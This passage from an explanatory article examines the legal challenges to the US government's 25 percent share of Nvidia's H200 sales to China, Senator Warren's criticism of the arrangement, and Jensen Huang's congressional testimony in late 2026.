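However, the harm to all of these plaintiffs comes from the licenses rather than directly from the payment. Dong links the two through Trump's statements suggesting that he would not have issued the licenses without the money. This is hard to show for the H20 because the promise of licenses came first. A judge might conclude that the sales would have gone ahead anyway and that striking down the charge would not help the competitor. The link is closer for the H200 because Trump announced the permission and the 25 percent charge together. Even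 then, a plaintiff would need evidence of lost business or higher costs, and Nvidia's tiny H20 sales would have provided little.

States have a more direct claim. If the payment lowers Nvidia's taxable income, a state that taxes the company collects less. For example, a $150 million payment would cost a state $1.2 million if it taxed income at 8 percent and attributed a tenth of Nvidia's income to sales there. The state would have to show that Nvidia actually paid, and the government would surely reply that the licensed sales had raised the company's income by more than the charge reduced it.

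Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company, rather than the government, in Delaware in January 2026. They argued that ECRA forbids the government to demand payment in connection with an export license. They asked for access to Nvidia's records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement, so a victory might have made the deal's terms public without deciding whether it was legal. The Congressional Research Service described the suit in March and mentioned no ruling.

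If nobody with standing sues, Congress may in practice decide whether the arrangement survives. One House bill, H.R. 6875, would block licenses for certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. Another, H.R. 5955, would ban fees like Nvidia's and AMD's and refund them. A refund would remove the companies' fear of suing to recover their money, but the ban would also end any reason the payments gave the administration to grant the licenses. Neither bill had become law by late March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still listed legislation on export-control revenue among the steps Congress could consider.

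## How did Warren's criticism develop when the government's share rose to 25 percent?

Warren opposed the sale of the H200 before the 25 percent charge became public. On 3 December 2025, five days before Trump's announcement, she and Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about reports that the administration might allow the sale. In the letter, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they applied much of her April case against the H20 to the more powerful H200.

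The senators also had new evidence from the administration. In November the Justice Department had charged several people with trying to smuggle H200s and similar chips to China. It warned that China wanted such chips to modernize its military, design and test weapons of mass destruction, and run surveillance systems. The senators asked why the Commerce Department would license exports that prosecutors were trying to stop.

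They also criticized how the department made its decisions. The public deserved "a deliberate, fact-based process", they wrote, not one that took place "at donor dinners at Mar-a-Lago", Trump's Florida club, or in private meetings with China's president, Xi Jinping. In August the six senators had objected to the payments companies would make to the government, but Warren was now more concerned with what Jensen Huang might have gained through donations and private access to Trump.

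### The "money talks" speech

Huang was in Washington on the day of the letter. He met Trump and then met privately with the Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Trump cleared the H200 the following Monday.

In a Senate speech on Thursday 11 December, reported by Newsio, Warren said the decision "sells out American national security". She explained it by saying that "money talks", and pointed to the Mar-a-Lago dinner and donations for the ballroom Trump was adding to the White House. Alper (2025) reported for Reuters that she called on Huang and Lutnick to testify before Congress. She also asked whether Trump would "muzzle his own Justice Department" to hide what he was doing.

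White House spokesman Kush Desai answered the last point by saying there was an "obvious difference" between chips smuggled to unknown buyers and chips exported to designated users after national security inspections, according to The American Bazaar. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, since a government can ban unlicensed sales of a product and still license some. But it doesn't address the Justice Department's warning about what China would do with the chips. An inspection before export can confirm which chips are being shipped, but it can't prevent a Chinese company from later renting the computing power to a military laboratory.

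### Did the donations buy the license?

Much of what Warren described did happen. Huang attended a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2025. Tomazin (2026) reported in *Sex-Mad CEO Cornered Over Mar-a-Lago Dinner With Trump* that Huang acknowledged under questioning in December 2026 that he had contributed to Trump's inauguration fund and that Nvidia had given $25 million for the ballroom. He said the company gave the money for a "United States ballroom", not for Trump's. Warren also says Huang paid $1 million, the reported price per head, to dine with Trump, but Huang denies paying it.

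The evidence that this money bought the H200 license is much weaker. The dinner is particularly weak evidence, because Huang reportedly used it to argue against restricting the H20, and the government restricted the chip soon afterward. At most, Nvidia gained a short delay from the dinner that spring.

The H200 decision also has other explanations, including the trade negotiations with Beijing and the hope of weakening Huawei. The government's 25 percent share gave Trump another reason to approve the sales. If he approved them for the revenue, he did not need a ballroom donation to persuade him, although both could have played a part.

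Still, $25 million is very little compared with what a license could be worth to Nvidia. A company might reasonably give that much for even a small chance of a favorable decision. It might also give to stay on good terms with a president who can hurt its business in many ways. Distinguishing between these motives would require records of who recommended the sale and why.

### Warren's demands for records and testimony

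Democrats were in the minority, and Warren, as a ranking member, could not subpoena those records alone. But ECRA requires the Commerce Department to share license information with a congressional committee that has jurisdiction over export controls if its chair or ranking member asks. After the clearance, Warren and Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this provision to demand the H200 records. The law forbids individual members to publish confidential material they obtain this way, so the public might not have learned what the records contained even if the demand had succeeded.

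She had no such means of obtaining testimony. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she invited Huang on 4 June 2026 to a public hearing on AI a week later, where he could give Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China. Huang declined and suggested that committee members visit Nvidia's headquarters in California, Herald Business reported. He then went to a private dinner with Senate Republicans. In a statement released by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren answered that he had found time for Mar-a-Lago and for a trip to meet Xi, but not "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public".

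Warren had already responded to the trip to China in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump's Clearing the Sale of Advanced AI*. Huang joined Trump's plane in Alaska after a last-minute invitation, and Warren said that "we all knew what was coming". She suggested that Trump cleared the chips to please either Xi or a donor to his ballroom. She also warned that Nvidia could now put Chinese buyers ahead of American startups and universities.

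### The GAIN AI Act and the January rule

Warren had already joined Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, in supporting a bill that addressed this concern about American buyers. The GAIN AI Act would require chip companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. To get an export license, a company would have to certify that it had done so.

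The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill it, including at his closed-door meeting with Republican senators. A year later she said that Huang had won "another year with no new restrictions" and that she and her colleagues were working to pass the dropped provisions in 2026. As of early December 2026, the act was not law.

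Part of the idea still became policy in January 2026, when a BIS rule required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply and that sales to China would not delay those customers' orders. Warren welcomed this priority for American customers as an idea from the GAIN AI Act, but said in the same statement that BIS should not approve any H200 licenses.

These positions are consistent if her two complaints about the sales are treated separately. Giving American buyers priority helps a startup that can't get enough chips, but it doesn't stop a Chinese military laboratory from getting them afterward. The GAIN AI Act has the same limitation, because a company with chips to spare could meet its conditions and still apply to sell H200s to China. During a severe shortage, the bill might work almost like a ban, since American customers would buy every available chip. But that effect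 would fade as supply grew or as Americans moved on to newer chips, and the H200 was already a generation old.

Her later warning that Nvidia could favor Chinese customers is harder to reconcile with the January rule, which was supposed to prevent that. The warning makes sense if she doubted that BIS would check the companies' certifications.

### From "trivial" shipments to $2.4 billion

Few of the sales that Warren feared took place in the first half of 2026. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that very few chips had been shipped, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

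Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the H20 and H200 generation) to China in the quarter it reported in November. According to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), it also announced that it had stopped shipping them despite still having American approval, and it left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast.

If all of those chips were H200s and customs valued them at their sale price, the 25 percent tariff would have brought in $600 million, about nine times what the government could have collected on all known sales under the 15 percent deal. Revenue gave the government negligible reason to approve sales under the first deal, but by the autumn of 2026 it had become a more plausible motive.

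On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which has a Republican chairman, released files showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The committee said that the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The designation does not show that the armed forces would use these chips, but it makes Desai's assurance about "specifically designated end users" less comforting, because some of the approved buyers were companies that the government had officially linked to the Chinese military.

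Most of the approved chips were probably never exported. At $12,300 each, the price implied by the H20 orders of early 2025, $2.4 billion would buy about 195,000 chips, or a third of the number approved. The H200 is more powerful and presumably costs more, so the true number is probably lower. Nvidia's halt kept the rest out of China for the time being, but an unused license can still be used later.

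### How Huang says the 25 percent was set

On 1 December 2026 Huang answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours. The transcript, which the committees published three days later, contains the first detailed account of how Trump and Nvidia arrived at the H200 charge. "President Trump started at 50 percent, and I thought 50 percent was too high", Huang said. He suggested 15 percent, and accepted 25 when Trump decided on it.

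This negotiation was separate from the one over the H20 in August 2025. For the H200, Huang offered the rate he and Trump had already agreed on for the weaker H20. On sales of $2.4 billion, the government would have received $1.2 billion under Trump's opening figure and $360 million under Huang's.

The account comes from Huang, one of the two people involved. Newsweek asked the White House for comment, but Cameron's article includes no reply. Huang also told the House members that he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of a smuggling scandal, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). But he was specific about the percentage, and he had no obvious reason to invent a higher opening demand from a president whose goodwill he needed.

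If the account is accurate, it helps Warren's argument in two ways. First, Huang, the head of the company that pays, treated the import tariff and the license as one bargain in which Nvidia could ship its chips in return for payment to the government. The administration's best defense against the fee ban is that the two are separate. Second, the percentage appears to have been haggled over. In the exchange that Cameron quotes, neither man related it to the cost of inspecting the chips or to the risk of selling them.

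Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25 percent on its Blackwell chips. Blackwell sales to China were still hypothetical, but his answer shows how easily the arrangement could extend to the next chip. Meeks said the testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

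### Did Warren raise the payment at the December 2026 hearing?

Warren finally questioned Huang in public on 3 December 2026, a year to the day after her letter with Kim. By then, Republicans were also concerned about a scandal involving Nvidia. Reports said that Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed had reached China illegally, and Huang had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

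Warren did not mention the 25 percent in her opening statement, which appears in full in YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). She said the main questions were how Huang had raised his company's profits by endangering national security and "why our government let him do that". She asked whether the reason was the inauguration gift, the dinner or the ballroom ("Could it be because..."). She added that Trump "apparently" still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and that the Lutnick family's company "evidently" held some too. Her August 2025 complaint had been about a commission for the government, but she now suggested that the president and his commerce secretary might be profiting personally.

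In the questions that news reports quote, Warren asked Huang about smuggling. She asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about it, and he said, "Not that I recall". As far as he knew, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records either, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Warren was testing Trump's statement that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official also said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. These assurances are much weaker if nobody has asked the company's chief executive what happened.

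She left the payment out, which is a little surprising because the 25 percent share had been public for a year and the committee oversees the agency that grants the licenses. Trump's demand for 50 percent did not become public until the House published its transcript the next day. She may have thought that smuggling and personal enrichment would win more Republican support, but she omitted the part of her case that needed the least inference. Trump had announced the payment himself, while the claim that donations influenced him depended on motives nobody had proved.

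Warren also said that Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China", but the H200 figures don't support this. The government had approved fewer than 580,000 H200s, and Nvidia had probably shipped at most a third of them. She may have been counting earlier H20 sales as well.

Huang conceded that, "regretfully", people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, asked why he supported selling chips to a country he agreed was a threat, he said older American chips should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called that "totally unacceptable".

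Huang had briefly stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive during the scandal, and Warren had said he got his job back after Trump intervened with the board. Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the post, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. These contacts show an unusually close relationship, but they came long after the H200 decision and so cannot explain it.

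Lutnick is better placed than Huang to explain why the government approved the sales. Warren asked for his testimony in her December 2025 speech, and he is due before the committee on 17 December 2026. After hearing Huang, the senators authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear.
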